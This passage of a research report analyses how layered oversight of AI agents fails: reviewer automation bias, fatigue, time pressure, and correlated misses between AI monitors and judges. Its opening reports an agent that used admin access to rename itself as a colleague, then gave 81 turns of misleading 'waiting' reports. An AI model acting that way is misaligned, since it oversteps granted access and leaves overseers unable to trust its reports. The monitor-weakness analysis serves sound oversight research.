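An agent's own summary can narrow the question in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports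 would have learned that the task was late, but not that the agent had renamed its account.

Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the full record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and the study concerned agents, not human reviewers. It shows that the full record often contains evidence that a summary could leave out, but not how often summaries do so. There is a similar concern in medicine. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, notes that AI writes for doctors can omit or silently rearrange what happened in a consultation, and a doctor who accepts the note then reasons from it. This argument is based on an analogy with other automated aids, and nobody has yet measured the effect directly.

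There is better evidence on how passing tests affect reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a fault that the checks did not catch (a silent defect). The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

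The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, a miss rate of 61%. Few of them simply trusted the checks. In 65 of the 71 cases the person did something more, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| Where the review stopped | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
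| The person did only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example | 23 |
| The person tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In about four misses out of five, the reviewer produced no evidence that could have revealed the defect. One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero, but a test with cancelled charges would not have.

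The participants did not know they had missed anything. In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to estimate their miss rate.

The 61% figure is specific to these defects, which the researchers planted. The share that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. Every task also came with checks, so we can't tell whether people would have reviewed the code more widely without them.

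Developers take similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, explored how software developers supervise coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study's finding that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In both cases, developers rely on the agent's own material to decide what to examine. The study did not measure how often developers missed problems.

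When an AI model chooses what auditors read, the narrowed scope is harder to notice because the audit may catch more faults overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and auditors can open 200 changes and find 90% of the faults in them. A random sample would include about 20 faulty changes, of which they would catch 18. If a model picks a sample that includes 60 faulty changes, they catch 54, and the audit's miss rate falls from 82% to 46%. But suppose the model picks none of ten faulty changes because it cannot recognise their faults, and a monitor from the same model family misses the same ten. A random audit would catch about two of them, but the AI-guided audit catches none, so despite its lower miss rate it finds no faults that the monitor missed.

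Scope framing can affect every layer in the code example. The platform team's instructions set what the monitor checks, the agent's summary influences what the reviewer checks, and a model's selection limits what the audit covers. If all three omit the same kind of fault, careful work within each layer will not reveal it.

### Automation bias and the physician trial

Even when a fault is within scope, an earlier verdict can draw attention away from it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. In the code example, the monitor's verdict can bias the reviewer in this way, and the model that selects what the auditors read can bias them too.

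Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI aid goes wrong. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers said that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, then lowered its accuracy to 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

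The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. A pilot test had matched the blocks for difficulty, so harder recordings probably don't explain the drop. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants, as a layer of oversight, failed to correct 42% of its errors. They could replay each recording as often as they liked, so haste was not the cause.

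From the second block onwards, the people advised by the AI were right more often than it was, so they resisted its bad advice to some extent. But they were right less often than people who judged the same recordings unaided, so by then the AI's advice was making their judgments worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

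In the same trial, half of the participants had to record their own classification before they saw the AI's, a popular remedy that psychologists call cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to overrule bad advice more often. In the last block, the group got 52% correct, close to what guessing would produce, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The difference is only a little more than one recording in ten for each person.

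This group's unaided first answers stayed about as accurate as before, so its members were giving up correct judgements. Their confidence in those answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

The trial is less useful as a source of miss rates because its malfunction was unusual. Few real systems go from 90% to 0% accuracy in 30 cases. The blocks also always came in the same order, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. A real fault might well be subtler and harder to notice, but a real doctor would have other information about the patient.

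Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same decide-first step to developers of AI agents, and some evidence supports it. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey reported that automated advice reduced the harm from time pressure, but only if it came after the person's own assessment. Their experiments tested whether advice helps people who are in a hurry, while the physician trial tested whether people notice that the advice has gone bad. A company that adopts the step should not assume that it protects against a failing monitor. The company would at least have a record of the reviewer's first judgement, which in the trial's later blocks was better than the final one.

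Experience offers some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These results show how people respond to what they believe is AI advice, but they are not estimates for any system in use.

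If each doctor sees only a few cases, someone who reviews all the cases together may notice a decline sooner. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers could track changes across many patients. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. It would add a layer to a stack that does not depend on anyone's attention to a particular case, although a few rare faults would barely change the totals.

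### Approval fatigue and social shirking

Many agents ask permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who keep approving these requests stop paying close attention to them. They don't give a figure for how much this raises the miss rate, but the effect is plausible because most requests are harmless and careful reading seldom finds a problem. If one in 500 changes is faulty, a reviewer who reads 20 a day will see a fault about once every five working weeks.

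Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's economic version of this argument. Checking takes effort, and when errors are rare an organisation has to pay more to keep people checking. It may then rationally choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures.

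In the coding experiment, alertness may have faded quickly after a visible failure. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because only six people were in the second situation and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across the whole experiment, though, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

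People may also relax because they know that another check exists. This is called social shirking, and Sagan worried about it among nuclear guards. In a stack, the reviewer may count on the later audit, while the auditors assume that review would have caught anything serious.

In a related experiment on airport security, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only a small window, which they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they searched. In half of the trials, an automated aid first indicated whether the bag held a threat. When a bag was safe, people who had the aid stopped searching sooner and uncovered less of the image.

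Although people searched for less time with the aid, they found about 90% of the weapons with or without it, probably because the aid missed only one weapon in 30. With a weaker monitor, people who shortened their search in the same way would miss more. These participants were relying on a machine that had already given its answer, which differs somewhat from the social shirking Sagan described. To measure social shirking in a code review, a company could tell some reviewers that an audit will follow and others that they are the last check, then compare their miss rates. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

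Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Scope framing and thin attention would then reinforce each other with each new version of the agent.

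This position paper bases its argument on earlier research about automation, people's own accounts and early studies of AI use. It discusses the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. That difference is real, but it does not show how fast reviewers' skill declines, or whether it declines at all in people who still write code themselves. Until someone follows the same reviewers for months, an estimator has good reason to distrust a miss rate measured in their first week, but no good basis for correcting it.

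Attention problems affect every layer that depends on a person, including the on-call engineer who answers alerts. An automated monitor won't miss a fault out of boredom, but if people relax because of its verdicts, they become less likely to catch its mistakes.

### Less time for each item

In the luggage experiment, participants who had ten seconds for each bag missed about 6% of the weapons, while those who had five seconds missed about 16%. Part of the increase may come from the rules, because a failure to answer in time counted as "no threat". What happens when time runs out also matters in real oversight, and OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts has the safer default, a pause.

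Time made less difference in a test of matching faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Before any automated help, participants were right about 68% of the time when they had ten seconds to look and 63% when they had two. The effect of a shorter review depends on the task, and a company could not apply the numbers from either experiment to code review.

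In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This difference does not show that another five minutes would have helped, because fixing a defect itself takes time and participants chose their own pace. An experiment would have to assign review times at random to measure their effect.

The time reviewers have for each item depends on volume as well as deadlines. An engineer with four hours a day for review has ten minutes for each change if the agent produces 24, but five if it produces 48. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and would have had under seven minutes for each transcript if they worked eight hours a day.

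Shorter release cycles add to the pressure on human checks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Wired that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that this had caused release cycles to "come down greatly". He also said, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that this had made it harder to coordinate on safety.

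Chen did not say that reviewers had less time. A company can release models more often without rushing reviewers if it hires more of them or gives them less other work. The New York Times report about rushed testing at OpenAI is more direct evidence, but it concerns measures the company never added and gives no figure for how much a hurried reviewer misses.

Short review time is the most likely of the three mechanisms to weaken several layers at once, because one release date can set the deadline for all of them, as in the deadline weeks of the code example. On-call staff can face the same pressure to let a test keep running.

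### How the mechanisms make one another worse

So far we have taken the mechanisms separately, but in practice one often brings on another. There are four main links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Link | What it looks like in code review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less time makes a reviewer lean on what is supplied | A hurried engineer reads the summary and the monitor's verdict instead of the code | Measured for short verdicts, with mixed results; only argued for summaries |
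| A narrow summary steers attention | The engineer looks hardest at the files the summary mentions | Only argued for summaries; measured for expectations about where a target will be |
| High volume cuts the time for each item | Twice as many changes halve the time for each | True by arithmetic if hours stay fixed; the harm from less time is measured in other tasks |
| The next layer inherits the first one's record | The auditors start from the summary that the engineer approved | Only argued, with one documented example |

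The face-matching experiment is the best test of whether haste increases reliance. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of trials after two seconds' viewing and 14.8% after ten. Some of that increase doesn't show greater reliance, because participants' first answers were worse after two seconds and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right.

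Hua and colleagues expected haste to make people accept the system's errors, which matters more for oversight, but they did not find a significant effect. When the system was wrong, its answer cut participants' accuracy by 44% after two seconds' viewing and by 31% after ten. That difference fits their prediction, but each condition included only two such errors, too few to settle the question. Low confidence was more clearly linked to accepting errors. When the system was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt definite. A short review could therefore increase reliance on the system if it leaves people less sure.

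In the luggage experiment, by contrast, time pressure did not make people rely more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found this effect put participants under much greater pressure. The aid in the luggage experiment was also right only 85% of the time, and people did slightly better without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. The experiments suggest that haste increases reliance when the pressure is severe or the aid is clearly better than the person. A coding agent's summary may often meet the second condition, since it comes from the system that wrote the code.

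Rieger and colleagues also varied where the weapons were. In each half of the experiment, 70% of them appeared in the same quarter of the image, so participants could learn to expect them there. With ten seconds, people were as good at finding weapons in unexpected places as in the expected one. With five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points worse at finding those in unexpected places. The experiment therefore measured an interaction between expectation and time. A summary that mentions three files and leaves out a fourth might have a similar effect, so that a reviewer misses few problems in the fourth file on a quiet day and more when rushed before a release. But participants learned the location from experience, not from a summary, so the experiment doesn't show that summaries have this effect.

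The documented example of an inherited record is the AI write-up in METR's investigation that did not make an agent's deception clear. Anyone who relied on it would have been working from the agent's version of events. An audit that starts from the summary the reviewer approved has the same weakness, and its auditors may trust the summary more because a person signed it off.

None of these experiments varied all three mechanisms. The luggage study came closest. It used two time limits and varied whether an aid was present and whether the target was in an expected place, but participants always answered the same question, whether the bag contained a gun or a knife. Hua and colleagues also kept the question fixed while varying time and recording answers before and after automated advice. Anyone estimating the combined effect of a narrow brief, divided attention and a short deadline therefore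 has to assume a range, using the arithmetic given later.

### When human review works

Human reviewers do much better when they have some indication of where to look. Participants in the coding study readily identified faults that made the supplied checks fail. They fixed 28% of silent defects before the researchers showed them their results halfway through, and 51% afterwards. They did extra checks no more often than before, but more of their checks produced evidence of the defect, and they recognised it more often. Practice may account for part of the gain.

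Reviewers also do better when they know what kind of mistake to expect. According to Wharton's summary, organisations benefit when an AI system is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then save their effort for the weak ones. Passi and Singh add that a reviewer needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, and have the power and time to step in.

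Whether a human layer makes the stack safer depends on what the human is allowed to do. In the face-matching experiment, automated help raised people's accuracy from 65% to 79%, but the system alone would have scored 92%. People overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. A code reviewer who sees only what the monitor has passed can't undo the monitor's catches, so any fault the reviewer finds is a gain. An on-call engineer who can dismiss the monitor's alerts can, like the people in the experiment, overrule it when it is right and let through faults it had caught.

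Skill in the work itself seems to matter more than practice with AI. Beginners in the coding study fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were no better at finding the defects than those who rarely did.

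## Measuring whether automated checkers miss the same faults

Automated checkers are easier to test than people. A company can run its monitor and an AI reviewer on the same 500 faults in an afternoon, without fatigue or changing habits affecting the results. It can then count how many faults both miss, so it has little reason to assume that their misses are independent.

### Counting joint misses

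The test needs a set of known faults, and every layer has to check every fault, including those that an earlier layer would have stopped in daily use. The estimator counts how many faults each layer misses and how many they all miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor and an AI reviewer produce these results:

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches | 414 | 36 | 450 |
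| Monitor misses | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

Of the 500 faults, the monitor misses 10% and the reviewer misses 12%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 0.1 × 0.12 × 500 = 6 faults, but both miss 24, four times as many. The reviewer misses 48% of the faults that got past the monitor, compared with 12% of all faults.

Researchers often report the overlap as a correlation called phi (φ), which is 0 if two checkers' misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. For checkers with miss rates p and q,

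joint miss rate = pq + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Phi in the example is about 0.37. At that value, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 4.3% of faults, instead of the 1% the product rule predicts. The product rule underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checkers are better. If each missed only 1%, the same phi would give a joint miss rate of 0.38%, about 38 times the predicted 0.01%.

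The result also depends on where the faults come from. In the code example, the monitor belongs to the same model family as the agent, so it may do well on faults that people planted and badly on the agent's own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the builder's own faults by its miss rate on faults someone else planted. If the monitor misses 25% of the agent's faults and 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and a test using only planted faults would make the monitor look much safer than it is.

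### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers tested the independence assumption on human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used a two-program form of this method to control its wing slats and flaps. Supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, so most of them would very rarely fail at once.

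Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

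Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. In a follow-up paper, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the faults that caused these shared failures.

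Some supporters of the method disliked the result, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of making inaccurate statements about the work. The experiment is a limited guide to other systems because it used one problem and most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience. It also counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, although only one of these, the launch decision, was a true output.

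### Difficulty and the covariance identity

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical reason to expect such results. They argued that variation in how hard inputs are is enough to make separately written programs fail together. The same argument applies to checkers, with faults in place of inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) sets it out step by step.

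Let θ(x) be the difficulty of fault x, meaning the probability that a checker picked at random from all those a team might have built would miss it. If two teams build their checkers separately, the probability that both miss fault x is θ(x) × θ(x), so for any one fault the two are independent. But the joint miss rate is an average over all faults, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

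joint miss rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty across faults is never negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally difficult. So we should expect two separately built checkers to miss more of the same faults than the product rule predicts.

Littlewood and Miller later extended this to teams that work by different methods, so that a fault may be hard for one and easy for the other. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties under the two methods,

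joint miss rate = (average θ₁) × (average θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative, and the pair then misses fewer faults than it would if the two methods failed independently.

An invented example shows both cases. Checkers A and B work in the same way, and C works differently:

| | Share of faults | A misses | B misses | C misses |
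|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 80% | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Subtle faults | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| All faults | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three checkers miss 10% of faults, so the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 1% for any pair. A and B jointly miss 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2% of faults, a covariance of 0.01. A and C jointly miss 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.005, or 0.5%, a covariance of −0.005. The deadline weeks in the earlier example worked the same way, except that the week varied instead of the fault.

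Ghanem applies the identity to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. Ghanem argues that if both come from the same family, the checker tends to treat the writer's usual patterns as normal, which would raise the covariance further. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, but mentions two 2026 studies that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and found substantial shared failure.

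Popov and Littlewood call Eckhardt and Lee's model essentially conceptual, because its quantities are hard to estimate. One run of one checker shows whether it missed a fault, but not how likely checkers in general were to miss it. To estimate a fault's difficulty, researchers have to look at how other checkers did on it, and the estimate depends heavily on which checkers they choose.

### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

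The closest measurement to the stacks in this report comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested five layers that decide whether to let an AI agent carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The other four were AI judges, chat models that read the action and gave a verdict. They were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. The test used 1,119 actions with known correct verdicts, and 560 of them should have been blocked.

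Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 cases. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about six of the same cases (1.1%), but they both missed 29 (5.2%). Each judge therefore missed about half of the cases that the other missed. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the cases. It and one of these judges both missed seven cases (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

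To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts the joint miss rate into "multiplication-equivalent layers". The measure gives the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the single miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges, ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so together they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The score equals the number of layers when their misses are independent. If the other layers share all of the most accurate layer's misses, the score is at its minimum, which is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates and higher when they differ.

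The judges could also escalate an action to a human. Counting escalations as misses, Yang reports these values:

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Value if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 2 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 2 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 3 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 4 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 5 |

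The last row is based on only two joint misses, so it is very uncertain. The other rows show that adding a second, third and fourth judge helped little. Changing vendor did not help much either. Yang ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of actions, and its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34.

Yang also measured what a layer adds to judges that are already in place. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the cases that all three missed and a further layer caught. Across the four sets combined, the rule layer added 86 catches and the remaining judge added 22. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but added no catches, because the judges already caught those cases. A crude blocklist added nine catches, even though it missed 85.7% of cases by itself.

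These results favour mixing rules with AI judges, but a rule layer is useful only on work its rules cover. Yang developed the rule layer and tuned it on one of the three collections of actions, and the project's team added a rule when the second collection exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the cases in each. On the third collection, which covers areas the rules were not designed for, such as cloud identity and databases, they missed 52.9%. If a judge missed 10.5% of such cases, independently of the rules, both would miss 0.529 × 0.105 = 5.6% of them. That is slightly more than the 5.2% that the two overlapping judges both missed across all the collections.

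Yang then tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team, and every layer missed most of them. Pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored a little under halfway from the floor to independence, while pairs of judges scored 11% to 19% of the way. Pairing a judge with the rule layer was still better than pairing it with another judge, but the two layers' miss rates no longer multiplied almost perfectly, as they had in the main test.

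None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers. Someone who knew the rules could word an action to match none of them, so the values in the table can't be used to estimate security against deliberate evasion.

### Whether an escalation is a catch

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 cases to a human, far more than any other layer. There was no human in the experiment, so Yang calculated every result twice, counting escalations first as catches and then as misses. Five conclusions changed:

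| Result | Escalations count as catches | Escalations count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Cases GPT-5.5 adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with each other judge | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

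Yang calls these reversals, though some are better described as changes in size. They all go in the same direction, because counting escalations as catches makes the judge that escalates most look better. This way of counting makes an ordinary judge look like the most accurate of the four and a judge from another vendor look more independent than it is.

A joint estimate can count escalations as catches only if the human reviewer always stops the action, and as misses only if the reviewer never does. The reviewer is a separate layer, like the on-call engineer in the inventory. GPT-5.5 let 1.4% of the cases through and escalated another 8.4%. If the reviewer wrongly approved 30% of the escalated cases (an invented figure), the two layers would jointly miss 0.014 + 0.3 × 0.084 = 0.039, or 3.9%.

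### Why Yang did not claim independence

The rules and judges missed the same faults about as often as the product rule predicts for independent checkers. Yang tested the claim that they are independent and withdrew it. Failing to detect dependence is weak evidence of independence when joint misses are rare, and the rules and GPT-5.5 had only two.

The test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that one layer misses a fault when the other has missed it with the odds when the other has caught it. A ratio of 1 means the layers miss faults independently. Before collecting the new data from the Claude judges, Yang decided to accept a pair as practically independent only if the plausible range for its ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed, and three had too few cases to pass even if their layers had been perfectly independent. For rules and GPT-5.5, the range ran from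 0.31 to 10.02, which is consistent with anything from a tendency to miss different faults to a very strong overlap.

All four pairs passed a looser test, which required phi to be below 0.3. But the pair of GPT-5.5 and one of the Claude judges also passed, despite an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang rejected the test for failing to distinguish that pair from the other four. Anyone who multiplies a rule layer's miss rate by a judge's should therefore treat the product as a plausible central estimate and also calculate a worse case.

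According to Yang's records, one of the Claude judges was a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. The switch affected 79% of the relevant cases in the unfamiliar collection, compared with 32% in the collection used for tuning. A company that doesn't log this field may measure the overlap between two checkers and later find that one of them was a mixture of model versions.

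### AI judges that resemble one another

Other studies have found the same overlap between AI models on very different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

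Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models affects their use as judges of other models. Raw agreement is a misleading measure of similarity because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much two models agree beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Their measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

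Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without access to the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Part of the reason is that strong models resemble strong judges, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This suggests that a monitor similar to the agent will be too lenient about the agent's mistakes. The study shows only a correlation, however, and the researchers say that proving similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

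They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. If that trend has continued, replacing every checker with a better model could lower each checker's miss rate while increasing the overlap between the faults they miss.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a whole panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average phi between two judges was 0.391, and Kohli converted it into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey sampling:

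effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. By this formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Effective votes describe a panel in which the majority decides, whereas in a stack one catch is enough. The more relevant figure for a stack is that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independence would predict less than one. Yang's formula turns this into about 2.6 equivalent layers. (The next section converts the panel's result into a beta factor.)

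Changing the company behind a judge made little difference in Kohli's test. Pairs of judges from the same family averaged a phi only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the highest phi, 0.603, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a comparable result for ten judges with downloadable weights. Their errors overlapped enough that the ten were worth 3.51 independent judges, and neither model family nor instruction style accounted for the overlap.

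Kohli acknowledges that the test differs from code review. Human annotators disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so a judge could be marked wrong for siding with a sizeable minority. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

### Shared difficulty or shared design

Two checkers may miss the same fault because it is hard for any checker to detect, or because they share a blind spot. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap in what AI models miss comes from each cause.

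Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, attributes most of the overlap between models to question difficulty. Across 27,842 test questions, the typical agreement between two models was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure. Zinner then estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers and calculated the correlation that remained after allowing for it, which was −0.018, or practically zero. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families. The figures of 0.498 and −0.018 come from different measures, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that difficulty could explain nearly all of the typical overlap.

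Kohli reached almost the opposite conclusion. The panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with the questions divided more finely. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

Much of this disagreement may come from how each study defines difficulty. Kohli called a question difficult if human annotators disagreed about it, while Zinner called it difficult if AI models tended to get it wrong. Suppose every model misses a certain kind of bug because it was absent from their training data, but an ordinary programmer spots it at once. Kohli's method would count this as a shared blind spot, whereas Zinner's would attribute all the misses to the question's difficulty.

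Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) demonstrated the problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They first added question difficulty, estimated from the models' own answers, to the analyses of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They then estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone. Those models now appeared unrelated, though they probably share much of their design and training. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models returned. When the method used only similar models, it had treated any question they all got wrong as hard.

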